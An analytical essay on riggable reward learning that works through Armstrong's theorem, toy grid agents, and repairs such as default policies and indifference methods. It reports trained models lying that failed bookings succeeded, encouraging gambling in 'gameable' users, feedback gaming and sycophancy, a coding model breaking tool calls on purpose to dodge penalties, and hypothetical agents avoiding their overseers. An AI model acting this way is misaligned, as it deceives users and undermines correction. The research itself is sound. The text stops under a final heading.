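| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under relabelled R_B | 1 | 2 |
| Score under relabelled R_D | −1 | 0 |
| Function the child adopts | Relabelled R_B | Relabelled R_D |
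| Score that counts | 1 | 0 |

The child asks its mother and gets 1, instead of the 0 it would get by asking its father, although asking the father scores one point higher under both functions. Adding 1 to every score in the table gives 2 and 3 under the first function and 0 and 1 under the second, which are the scores of actions a0 and a1 in Armstrong's example. So for a single choice with known consequences, the general construction reproduces the 2018 example, apart from a constant.

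The first step matters more when the child's influence arises partway through the run. Suppose all four environments are equally likely, but the child may read its mother's diary, and so learn what she would say, before it asks anyone. If it learns that she would say "banker", asking her leads to R_B for certain, while asking the father leads to R_B or R_D with even odds. This is a last point of influence, so it can serve as h_m. The construction sets t = 1 for R_B and t = −1 for ½R_B + ½R_D, so t must be −3 for R_D. Once the child has read that its mother would say "banker", the relabelled R_B gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the relabelled R_D gives −3 and −2.

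Asking the mother at that point is worth 1, and asking the father is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Runs without such a diary entry score 0 throughout. The child therefore reads the diary and, if the entry is "banker", gives up a point to ask its mother. This policy counts as a sacrifice only because the comparison is allowed to start at h_m. Compared from the start of the run, it doesn't sacrifice reward with certainty to any other policy, because the entry may be "doctor", in which case the child gets 0 under both functions and no other policy is sure to do better.

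### A slight influence

The theorem applies however small the agent's influence is. Suppose the mother is 51% likely to say "banker" and the father 50%. The average functions after the two choices are now nearly the same, and the construction has to stretch the difference between them until one gets t = 1 and the other t = −1. This gives t = 99 for R_B and t = −101 for R_D:

- Asking the mother scores 99 or −101, and is worth 0.51 × 99 + 0.49 × (−101) = 1.
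- Asking the father scores 100 or −100, and is worth 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × (−100) = 0.

The child again gives up a point to ask its mother. But the two functions now differ by 200 points, whereas a difference of 2 was enough when the child knew both answers. In general, if asking one parent rather than the other raises the chance of R_B by δ, the construction makes the functions differ by 2/δ points.

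Theorem 7 classifies learning processes only as riggable or unriggable, not by degree, so both children fall in the same class. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong wrote that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and he left quantifying the rigging to later research.

### Two weak points in the theorem

The paper describes a relabelling as injective, meaning that it never sends two different functions to the same one, but the construction doesn't always satisfy this. It puts every candidate on a line, where the single number t identifies the function, and if there are three or more candidates, it may send some of them to the same function.

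For example, suppose a parent could also answer "lawyer", though the child knows that neither will. The corresponding function R_L is still a candidate. Let it give 10 for asking the mother and 4 for asking the father. If the construction reads off t from the history MB, R_L and R_B both get t = 1 because they both give MB a score of 10, so the relabelling merges two different functions.

A small perturbation repairs this. Replace σ(R) with σ(R) + εR for a small positive number ε. This still preserves weighted averages, and it is injective for all but finitely many values of ε. With ε = 0.01, the three functions become:

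| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled R_B | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Relabelled R_L | 1.1 | 2.04 |
| Relabelled R_D | −0.99 | 0.01 |

All three are now different. The child compares 1.1 with 0.01 and asks its mother, though the father is better by at least 0.94 under each function. With finitely many candidates, the repair always works because a small enough ε changes every score by less than the margins in the construction. Armstrong and colleagues use finite probability distributions and finitely many complete histories, so their setting meets this requirement.

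The other, more serious weak point is in the proof of the converse, which states that an unriggable process never leads to a sacrifice under any relabelling. The proof applies Proposition 6 to the relabelled process, which is also unriggable. But the four-function counterexample to that proposition also refutes the converse, even without a relabelling.

The converse does hold for affinely independent candidates such as R_B and R_D, because a relabelling carries their fixed probabilities over to the new functions. This matters because a claim that some reward function produces a certain result can be nearly empty, given that every policy is optimal under at least one function. With two candidates, however, some choice of rewards produces a sacrifice if and only if the process is riggable.

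### Possible and actual sacrifices

The theorem is less useful to a designer who has already chosen the reward functions. It guarantees only that some reward functions would lead to a sacrifice, and the ones it constructs depend only on one choice at one moment in the run. Nobody would write, for example, a career reward function that gives nothing for the career itself and an extra point for having asked the father.

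The theorem also doesn't show how common harmful rewards are. In the child's problem with known answers, the child's choice and its result depend on four scores, one for each parent under each reward function. If all four are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, their 24 possible orders are equally likely. One parent is the worse choice under both functions in 12 of these orders, but the child asks that parent in only 2 of the 24.

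The figure is very different if the rewards are drawn another way. Suppose each reward function is a constant drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both. The child then sacrifices reward whenever R_B's constant exceeds R_D's by more than 1, which happens about 40% of the time. Without the penalty, the child never sacrifices reward. Any estimate of how often riggable agents sacrifice reward therefore depends on assumptions about the rewards that are not part of the theorem.

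The second way of drawing them does resemble many practical cases in one respect, because influencing an answer usually takes time or effort, and a reward function often penalises that whatever else it rewards. The other post titled *Reward function learning* describes a robot for which this penalty is enough to sacrifice reward, without any relabelling. The robot starts in the middle of a small grid, with two uncooked pizzas one square to the north and a mud splatter one square to the south. One reward function gives half a point per pizza cooked, and the other rewards washing. Both subtract 0.05 for each turn the robot stays active. A lever two squares to the east makes the cooking function the correct one, and a lever to the west does the same for washing. Until the robot reaches a lever, each function has probability ½.

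| Policy | Score under the cooking function | Score under the washing function | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, walk to the cooking lever, then stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot's best policy is to cook the pizzas and then walk to the lever. The walk takes three extra turns and lowers the reward by 0.15 under both reward functions, but it makes the cooking count in full instead of by half. Armstrong writes that these later moves only "justify" the reward from the first move.

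If the robot lost no points for taking turns, the two policies would tie under each reward function and it would sacrifice nothing, like the child before the penalty. Any deduction between zero and one sixth of a point per turn makes the robot sacrifice reward. Above one sixth, the robot gets more reward by stopping after it has cooked.

A penalty makes an action a sacrifice only if it leaves the action worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point under R_B but earns it a point under R_D. Asking her then scores 9 under R_B and 2 under R_D, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. The child still asks her in order to hear "banker", and the learning process is as riggable as before, but asking her is no longer a sacrifice because it scores higher under R_D.

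## What have trained agents done?

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid where each turn reduces reward by the same amount under both reward functions, so a needless step loses reward under both. In one of their four settings, the agent learned to take needless steps. Some language models trained on users' feedback have also learned to get better feedback in ways nobody wanted, but doing so doesn't necessarily lower a model's reward under every candidate function.

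### The grid

The grid is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money is on the square north of the start, and a stethoscope is on the square south of it. R_B gives 10 for reaching the money, R_D gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 every turn. A run ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall or has taken ten steps.

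The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts. Before it asks, it gives each function probability ½, so the money is worth ½ × 10 = 5.

Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state and revises its estimates with experience. Each state combines one of the 12 squares with one of three beliefs (certain of R_B, certain of R_D, or undecided), giving 36 states. During training, the agent explored by taking a random action one time in ten. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setting.

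They compared this standard agent with another whose reward function is whatever the mother would name if the agent walked straight to her. The comparison agent can't change what she would have said, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. They treated its reward function as the correct one.

| What the agents believe | Standard agent's best policy | Score that counts for the standard agent | Its score if the mother is right | Comparison agent's score |
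|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both parents will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, with even odds on the answer | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

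### A walk to hear a known answer

When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the comparison agent goes straight to the money and gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent takes the money too, but walks to the mother and back first, which takes five turns in all and leaves it with 9.5. It knows what she will say, but R_B counts in full only on a history that contains her answer. If it went straight to the money, it would score 4.9, because half the weight would still be on R_D. The difference splits in the same way as before:

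9.5 − 4.9 = [9.5 − 9.9] + [9.9 − 4.9] = −0.4 + 5 = 4.6

Under R_B, the agent loses 0.4 by taking four extra turns but gains 5, because R_B is now the only reward function that counts the money. The agent also loses 0.4 under R_D, where it gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. The setting is deterministic, so each of the two policies leads to a single history, and the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

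It would do so even if it had to give up much more reward. With a penalty of c per turn, the walk is worth 10 − 5c and going straight to the money is worth 5 − c, so the agent takes the walk whenever c is below 1.25. When c is just under 1.25, the agent gives up almost 5 points under each function.

The result applies to the best policy the agent learned. The random actions it took during training would keep the loss from being certain.

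### Three results without strict dominance

When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would give it 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whereas taking the money without asking gives it ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. This policy scores −0.1 under R_D, the reward function either parent would have named. The agent has avoided learning, but no other policy dominates its choice, because going straight to the money earns 9.9 under R_B, the highest possible score.

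If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. It gets 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", for an average of 5.2. The comparison agent has to walk to the mother, and averages 5.0. By the mother's standard, the standard agent does well when the parents agree, but fetches the wrong object when they disagree and gets −0.3:

½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45

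The learning process is unriggable here and has only two candidate functions, so the agent's best policy cannot sacrifice reward with certainty.

When the parents always agree, both agents learn to ask the father and obey him. Like the robot that asks its owner whether to cook or wash, they would fail a test based on plain averages. They average 4.7 under R_B and 0.2 under R_D, whereas an agent that tossed a coin and went straight to one of the objects would average 4.9 and 0.4.

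The score of 2.45 is the "true" one only because Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that the mother is right. If the father were right instead, the standard agent would average 5.2, and the comparison agent would average ½ × 5.0 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25. The needless walk lowers the reward whichever parent is right.

All these scores can be worked out by hand. Training the agents also shows that an ordinary algorithm finds the policies without being told to influence its reward function. However, the researchers gave the agent its three possible beliefs as part of the state and fixed how each answer would change them. Language models are not usually trained with a list of possible beliefs.

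### Language models and simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 on the users' behalf. Training then made replies from the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated sixteenth less likely.

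In one type of conversation, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate the model poorly when it mentions the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should make the trip.

In another type, users describe a problem such as gambling or violence. Some of these users are "gameable", meaning that they reward replies that encourage the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice. It could rely on arbitrary signs. In one variant, the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully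 in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The researchers tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, the filter could stop the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

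These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how common it is. The users were simulated and the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both limits and point to a 2024 study by Wen and others that found similar effects with human evaluators. They also cite earlier experiments with recommender systems, by Carroll and others in 2022 and by Kasirzadeh and Evans in 2023, as evidence of incentives to influence users to get better feedback.

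The conversations were also short. Most of the training rewarded only one or two replies. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would slowly change what a person wants.

Williams and colleagues prefer to call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", because they think the model exploits a flaw in how users reward it and does not change the users' reward function. They note, however, that the mathematics allows either description. The case closest to changing the reward function is a set of conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the simulated user more likely to go ahead. The user then had a good experience and rated later replies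 more highly. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

Training of this kind also explains part of what puzzled Rohin Shah about an agent that knows how it will update. The model produces varied replies at random, and training makes the highly rated ones more frequent, so the model doesn't have to predict how feedback will change anything.

### Feedback from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model partly on the heart emojis that real users attached to its chatbot's replies. Meta first trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict how likely a reply is to receive a heart. It then trained three versions of a larger Llama model, with the same reward weights for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with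 at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The two versions trained on hearts ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. In one example, a user greeted the model and it replied that it had been nice chatting. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

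Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval is equivalent to an increase of about 19% to 37%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Most of the change they noticed was a more cheerful tone, which some users may simply have liked. The experiment shows that the training increased positive feedback, but not whether the replies were better or merely attracted more hearts.

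OpenAI had trouble with a similar signal in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which "may have played a part", and concluded that its changes together had weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it isn't a controlled test of the ratings.

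Cursor, the maker of the coding assistant Composer, at first discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, a discarded example counts as 0, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, which in this example lowers their score to −1 and makes trying the better choice.

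Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Meta's model, by contrast, asked fewer questions, also because of how its training assigned reward. Composer comes closer than Meta's model to an agent that learns from feedback while it works. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's developer turns user interactions into reward signals and releases a retrained version every five hours.

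### What a test for dominance would need

Neither Williams and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report testing whether a trained model did worse than an available alternative under every candidate reward function. The accounts of GPT-4o and Composer describe particular faults and don't make this comparison either.

The Meta experiment comes closest because it scored each version with three reward models. Giving hearts a weight of 0.3 lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16% and also lowered its safety score, but raised its heart score. So if the heart score is one of the candidate reward functions, the version trained without hearts doesn't dominate the heart-trained version. If only helpfulness and safety are candidates, the heart-trained version does worse on average under both, but a loss isn't guaranteed on every run. In any case, the three reward models were finished before the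 chat model's training began, and users' reactions during the test played no part in choosing among them.

An agent that influences its feedback often scores better under at least one candidate reward function. If a model persuades someone that gambling is a good idea, and the learning process then adopts a function that rewards gambling, the persuasion scores well under that function, so it is not a guaranteed sacrifice of reward.

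In a variation on the failed booking, both candidate reward functions subtract 0.1 for an unnecessary message. No flight is available, so the user stays at home whatever the assistant does. One function, R_T, is for a user who still wants to travel, and the other, R_H, is for a user who has come to prefer staying at home.

| | Report the error | Talk the user out of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Score under R_T | 0 | −0.1 |
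| Score under R_H | 5 | 4.9 |
| Function the assistant learns | R_T | R_H |
| Score that counts | 0 | 4.9 |

An assistant that maximises the score that counts would talk the user out of the trip, and would lose 0.1 under both functions. These numbers are invented. Williams and colleagues measured how harmful the replies were and what ratings they received, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether there was a sacrifice. To find out, a researcher would have to list the candidate functions, specify how feedback selects among them, and score the model's behaviour and an alternative under each one. The researcher would also have to show that the loss is certain, which is difficult when a language model produces its replies partly at random.

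### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* would make this kind of selection a permanent part of an agent. A neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asked for help with fitness, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would try to do well on these measurements, while the user's reports of satisfaction would be used to adjust which measurements the network used and how it combined them, so as to satisfy the user.

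They expect these adjustments to correct mistakes. In a podcast, Silver discussed the thought experiment of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He argued that a system that noticed people's distress would change its reward before that happened. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the approach needed an enormous amount of research.

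Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If satisfaction reports affect the reward, it could force the user to give good ones. He thinks adjusting the reward function wouldn't help, because every function the network could produce from such measurements would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. He is interpreting a short sketch, and admits he may have misread how the two levels fit together.

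Strict dominance would be a problem even if all the available functions were harmless. A fitness agent might find it easier to score highly when its reward function counts steps than when it counts sleep. It could then send a tiresome reminder that loses it a point under both functions but leads the user to ask for more walking, just as the child gives up a point to hear "banker". This assumes the agent takes future changes to its reward function into account instead of scoring everything by its present function. Silver and Sutton do not specify which kind of agent they mean in the passage Byrnes quotes from their proposal.

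For now, developers can often find and correct such behaviour, as Cursor did when it started counting broken tool calls as failures. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train the agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the training environment, and repeat. He thinks it works well now and will for some time, but he expects it to fail once agents can foresee a correction and plan around it. The agent in the grid does something similar on a very small scale. When both parents would say "doctor", an answer from either would correct its reward function, and the agent gets a higher score by avoiding both.

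## Can the learning process be repaired?

In the same grid, the comparison agent had no reason to avoid its parents, because Armstrong and colleagues had rebuilt its learning process so that nothing it did could change its reward function. Their method works for any learning process. Other researchers change how the agent scores its plans, or have it treat the reward function as a fact to discover. These repairs all limit what an agent can gain by influencing its own learning, but their drawbacks differ.

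### Using what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues explain their method with an envelope. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope contains an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own. A third instruction is to maximise the function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

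To apply this to a learning process ρ, a designer picks a fixed default policy π₀. In each environment μ, the probability that R is correct is the probability that the agent would have learnt R by following π₀:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The formula uses π₀ whatever the agent does, so the result depends only on the environment, as an uninfluenceable process requires. It also adds no new candidate reward functions. By the earlier proof, an agent with this process never sacrifices reward with certainty.

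Take the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and who loses a point by asking its mother.

| Default policy | Correct function | Score for asking the mother | Score for asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | R_B | 9 | 10 |
| Ask the father | R_D | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose | R_B or R_D, with even odds | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The child asks its father in all three cases, so it no longer gives up the point. With the first default, the child becomes a banker even though its father says "doctor", because it already knows what its mother would have said. The default determines the child's career, and the method gives the designer no way to choose which default to use.

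A default can be useful even if it would be a bad way to act. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It can check a guest's ID, but loses a point for doing so. A human also checks one guest in a hundred and deducts a point if the robot's decision was wrong. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times out of three.

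The robot averages about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. To repair this, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the drink reward depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband under a default policy of checking every ID. A robot that actually followed this policy would average −1 point per guest, but the policy correctly identifies the adults. The repaired robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

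In that example, it is easy to say what would have happened. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent can learn to estimate what would have happened in other cases, provided that whatever produces the reward function works the same way in the actual run and the hypothetical one. The estimate may take a lot of computation.

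They also point out that the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default. Suppose a household robot's default is to stand still in the hall. It floods the kitchen instead, and its owner tells it that dry floors matter. The owner would have said nothing to a motionless robot, so the robot ignores the instruction.

### Correcting the average

Armstrong and colleagues give a second method, which requires only the agent's ordinary predictions and a default policy. If an action would change the average reward function, the method adds another reward function that cancels the change:

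T(a) = average function before action a − average function expected after a

Both averages assume that the agent follows the default policy from then on. After taking a, the agent adds T(a) to whatever reward function it learns. In a longer run, the method repeats this correction at every step, starting from the corrected average.

Their example has two reward functions, R and R′. Let R count the windows a robot cleans and R′ the floors it washes. If the robot doesn't ask its owner what to do, it learns R. If it asks, it learns R or R′ with even odds. The default is not to ask, so the average starts at R, and asking would change it to ½R + ½R′. The correction for asking is therefore

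T = R − (½R + ½R′) = ½R − ½R′

| What happens | Function learnt originally | Function learnt after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't ask | R | R |
| It asks and hears "windows" | R | 3/2 R − ½R′ |
| It asks and hears "floors" | R′ | ½R + ½R′ |

The last two functions average to R, so asking no longer changes the average and the process is unriggable. But neither answer has the effect the owner intended. After "windows", the robot loses half a point for every floor it washes, so it would leave the floors dirty even if it had time to spare. After "floors", it gets half a point for each window and each floor, so it has no preference between them if it can do three of either in an hour.

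The function 3/2 R − ½R′ is outside the range of the original functions, because no mixture of R and R′ with positive weights produces it. This problem doesn't arise if the default is to ask, because the average then starts at ½R + ½R′ and both answers keep their original meaning. Only a robot that doesn't ask gets a corrected function, ½R + ½R′.

Whichever default the designer picks, the method only makes the process unriggable, which can achieve little. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function gives it a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides without changing which side it will play. Each function has probability ½ whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is already unriggable and the correction changes nothing.

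Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win, and loses 95% when it tries to lose. By swapping the reward functions and losing on purpose, it raises its average score from 0.6 to 0.95. This isn't a sacrifice of reward, because the two functions add up to 1 on every history, so a policy that does worse under one does better under the other. With four or more candidate reward functions, as the earlier counterexample showed, an unriggable process can even lead to a guaranteed sacrifice.

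### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent can also score every plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber. If the function changes later, the agent makes new plans with the new function, but it never counts the change as a gain. Only the first bracket of the earlier split remains. An agent whose present estimate is a weighted average of the candidate reward functions therefore never prefers a plan that sacrifices reward with certainty, even if its learning process is riggable.

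The agent still has to predict what it will do after its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take future changes to their reward function into account from agents that plan as if the current one will last. They compare the two in a grid where the user wants diamonds brought to a goal area, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks. The function becomes correct if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

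An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks, because after a correction it would stop collecting them. An agent that ignores future changes has no reason to avoid the user or step on the squares, and ends up collecting diamonds. These are the best policies for each type of agent, derived from the definitions rather than from training.

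An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can waste effort. Everitt and colleagues mention one that moves rocks into the goal area, then takes them out again after its reward function changes. A whole run can even be a guaranteed sacrifice of reward when no single plan in it was. Suppose a robot stands midway between a kitchen and a laundry, two steps from each, and has four turns. One reward function gives a point for reaching the kitchen and the other gives a point for reaching the laundry. Both subtract 0.1 per step. The owner switches between the two functions every turn, starting with the kitchen.

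The robot steps towards the kitchen, steps back, and steps towards the kitchen again. It then stops, because it can no longer reach the laundry. It gets a reward of −0.3 under both functions, whereas a robot that walked to the kitchen and stopped would get 0.8 under the first and −0.2 under the second.

The other drawback is that the agent may have no incentive to learn, as in the examples of the cakes and the deaths. Suppose a robot has time either to cook or to wash, and gets a point for doing the task its owner wants. It assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting cooking. If it meets the owner, it will find out which task they want and do it. If it avoids the owner, it will cook.

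| How the robot scores its options | Meeting the owner | Avoiding the owner | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have learnt | 1 | 0.7 | Up to 0.3 to meet the owner |
| By its present estimate, foreseeing a correction | 0.58 | 0.7 | Up to 0.12 to avoid the owner |
| By its present estimate, ignoring any correction | 0.7 | 0.7 | Nothing |

The 0.58 comes from a 70% chance of cooking, worth 0.7 by the present estimate, and a 30% chance of washing, worth 0.3. The robot in the second row would take a detour to avoid the one person who could tell it what to do. The robot in the third row is safer, but it won't take a detour to ask that person.

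Designers can give the agent a bonus for asking. Any positive bonus is enough for the robot in the third row, while the robot in the second row needs more than 0.12. But an agent that asks questions to get a bonus would also ask ones whose answers it already knows.

### Treating the reward function as a fixed fact

An agent in an assistance game does have a reason to ask the user, because it tries to maximise a fixed reward function that it doesn't know. Everitt and colleagues say that in the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds, provided it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy.

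In a reply to Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Rohin Shah argued that an optimal agent in such a game can't rig its learning. He contrasted this agent with a system made of an estimator and an actor. The estimator uses a fixed rule to infer the reward function from what people do. The actor understands the world and maximises the estimator's final output. If the actor has information the estimator lacks, it can gain by exploiting that difference.

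For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a person would truly benefit from a drug. Giving it is worth 5 if so and −10 if not. The estimator assumes that people who benefit from the drug ask for more 81% of the time and that others do so 1% of the time. After a request for more, it raises the probability of benefit from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.81) / (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.9

But the drug is addictive, and the actor knows that everyone who receives it asks for more. Giving it earns an expected 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5, against 0 for not giving it, so the actor gives it. A single agent that does both jobs knows that the request is certain whether or not the drug helps, so it learns nothing from the request. The probability of benefit stays at 0.1, and giving the drug is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.5.

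Armstrong's reply concerns the assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want, which observations alone can't supply. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, he describes a diner who keeps returning to a restaurant for Sichuan hot pot. This is evidence that the diner likes the dish, unless the restaurant belongs to a mobster the diner owes money to.

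Suppose people normally refuse heroin if asked first, but say they want it once they have been given it. Suppose also that the designers have assumed that people know their own reward function and try to communicate it. The agent must then find a reward function that fits both answers, such as one that rewards giving heroin before asking and penalises giving it after a refusal. An agent that settles on this function will give the drug without asking. It has updated correctly on a bad assumption, so it isn't rigging the learning process. It isn't sacrificing reward either, if this function is the only candidate left.

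Armstrong adds that calling a reward function "fixed" rules out very little. For example, a patient may want an operation only if they consent to it. A reward function that encodes this preference is fixed and reasonable, but it gives an agent a reason to talk the patient into consenting.

Shah replied that he had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game doesn't rig the learning process relative to the probabilities the game starts with. He said those probabilities and the updating rule can still lead to bad behaviour in other ways. He agreed that assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games don't come close to handling preferences that people acquire during the run, such as a taste for strawberries that an AI persuaded them to try.

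Armstrong acknowledged that he had misunderstood the original point. He accepted that an agent can't rig its learning if it updates only on things it can't influence, but warned that some processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an agent might start with even odds on cake and death, then update on whatever its programmer says. The agent can rig this process if it can influence the programmer, even though the process looks like ordinary learning from evidence.

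The two therefore agree on the logic, and the difficulty is practical. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn the link between behaviour and preferences from its own data, because it never observes the true reward. The usual assumption that people act roughly rationally doesn't hold for answers the agent has tampered with. Even with a correct link, the agent's incentive to gain information may be strong enough that it interrogates the user by force.

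### Making an agent indifferent

The repair for the concert robot is one of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call indifference methods. These methods adjust an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by making a particular event more or less likely. Designers can apply them without fully understanding the original reward function.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's repair with a default policy does not help people who want their actual decisions to control the agent. For them, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose counting only the drinks for guests whom a human picks at random for an ID check. The robot can't control whom the human checks, and the check corrects any wrong wristband, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands.

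Another method compensates an agent when its reward function changes. Suppose a robot expects to get 10 more points if it keeps cooking, but only 4 if its owner switches it to washing. The method gives it 6 extra points at the moment of the switch. The robot expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to prevent the switch or to bring it about. After the switch, it already has the extra points, so it tries to wash well.

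Unlike an agent in an assistance game, this robot won't help its owner discover that a switch is needed. The compensation rule is also unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete it without changing its expected reward, and they suggest a small adjustment that gives the agent a slight reason to keep it.

### Changing the process during a run

People often want to change a learning process after seeing how it works. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Suppose the child must follow what its father would have said, "doctor", but its aunt may change the rule to what its mother would have said, "banker". Each rule is uninfluenceable on its own, but if the child can persuade its aunt to switch, it will give up almost nine points to do so.

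A designer could also apply the default-policy method to the aunt, so that the rule depends on what she would have decided if the child had followed the default policy. This removes the child's incentive to persuade her, but it also prevents her from responding to what the child actually does, which was a main reason for keeping a person involved.

Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that treats its reward function as a fixed unknown fact but plans as if its learning process will never change. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace the process with one that always returns the agent's current reward function. The agent has no reason to resist the replacement or to request it.

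If people can't modify the process during the run, they have to get it right beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "asking a parent" requires a definition of "asking" and of "parent" that the agent can apply to the world. They suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. If the child could add only five percentage points to the chance that its aunt changes the rule, it would give up at most 0.45 points of reward to do so. But if R_B gave a million points instead of ten, the same influence would be worth almost 50,000 points.

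## What does dominance tell us about whether to trust an agent?

Designers who aren't sure their repairs have worked might check the finished agent for guaranteed sacrifices of reward. If they find one, something has gone wrong in the learning or the maximising. They learn much less from finding none, because an agent can lose chess games on purpose or drug people without sacrificing reward.

### What a sacrifice proves

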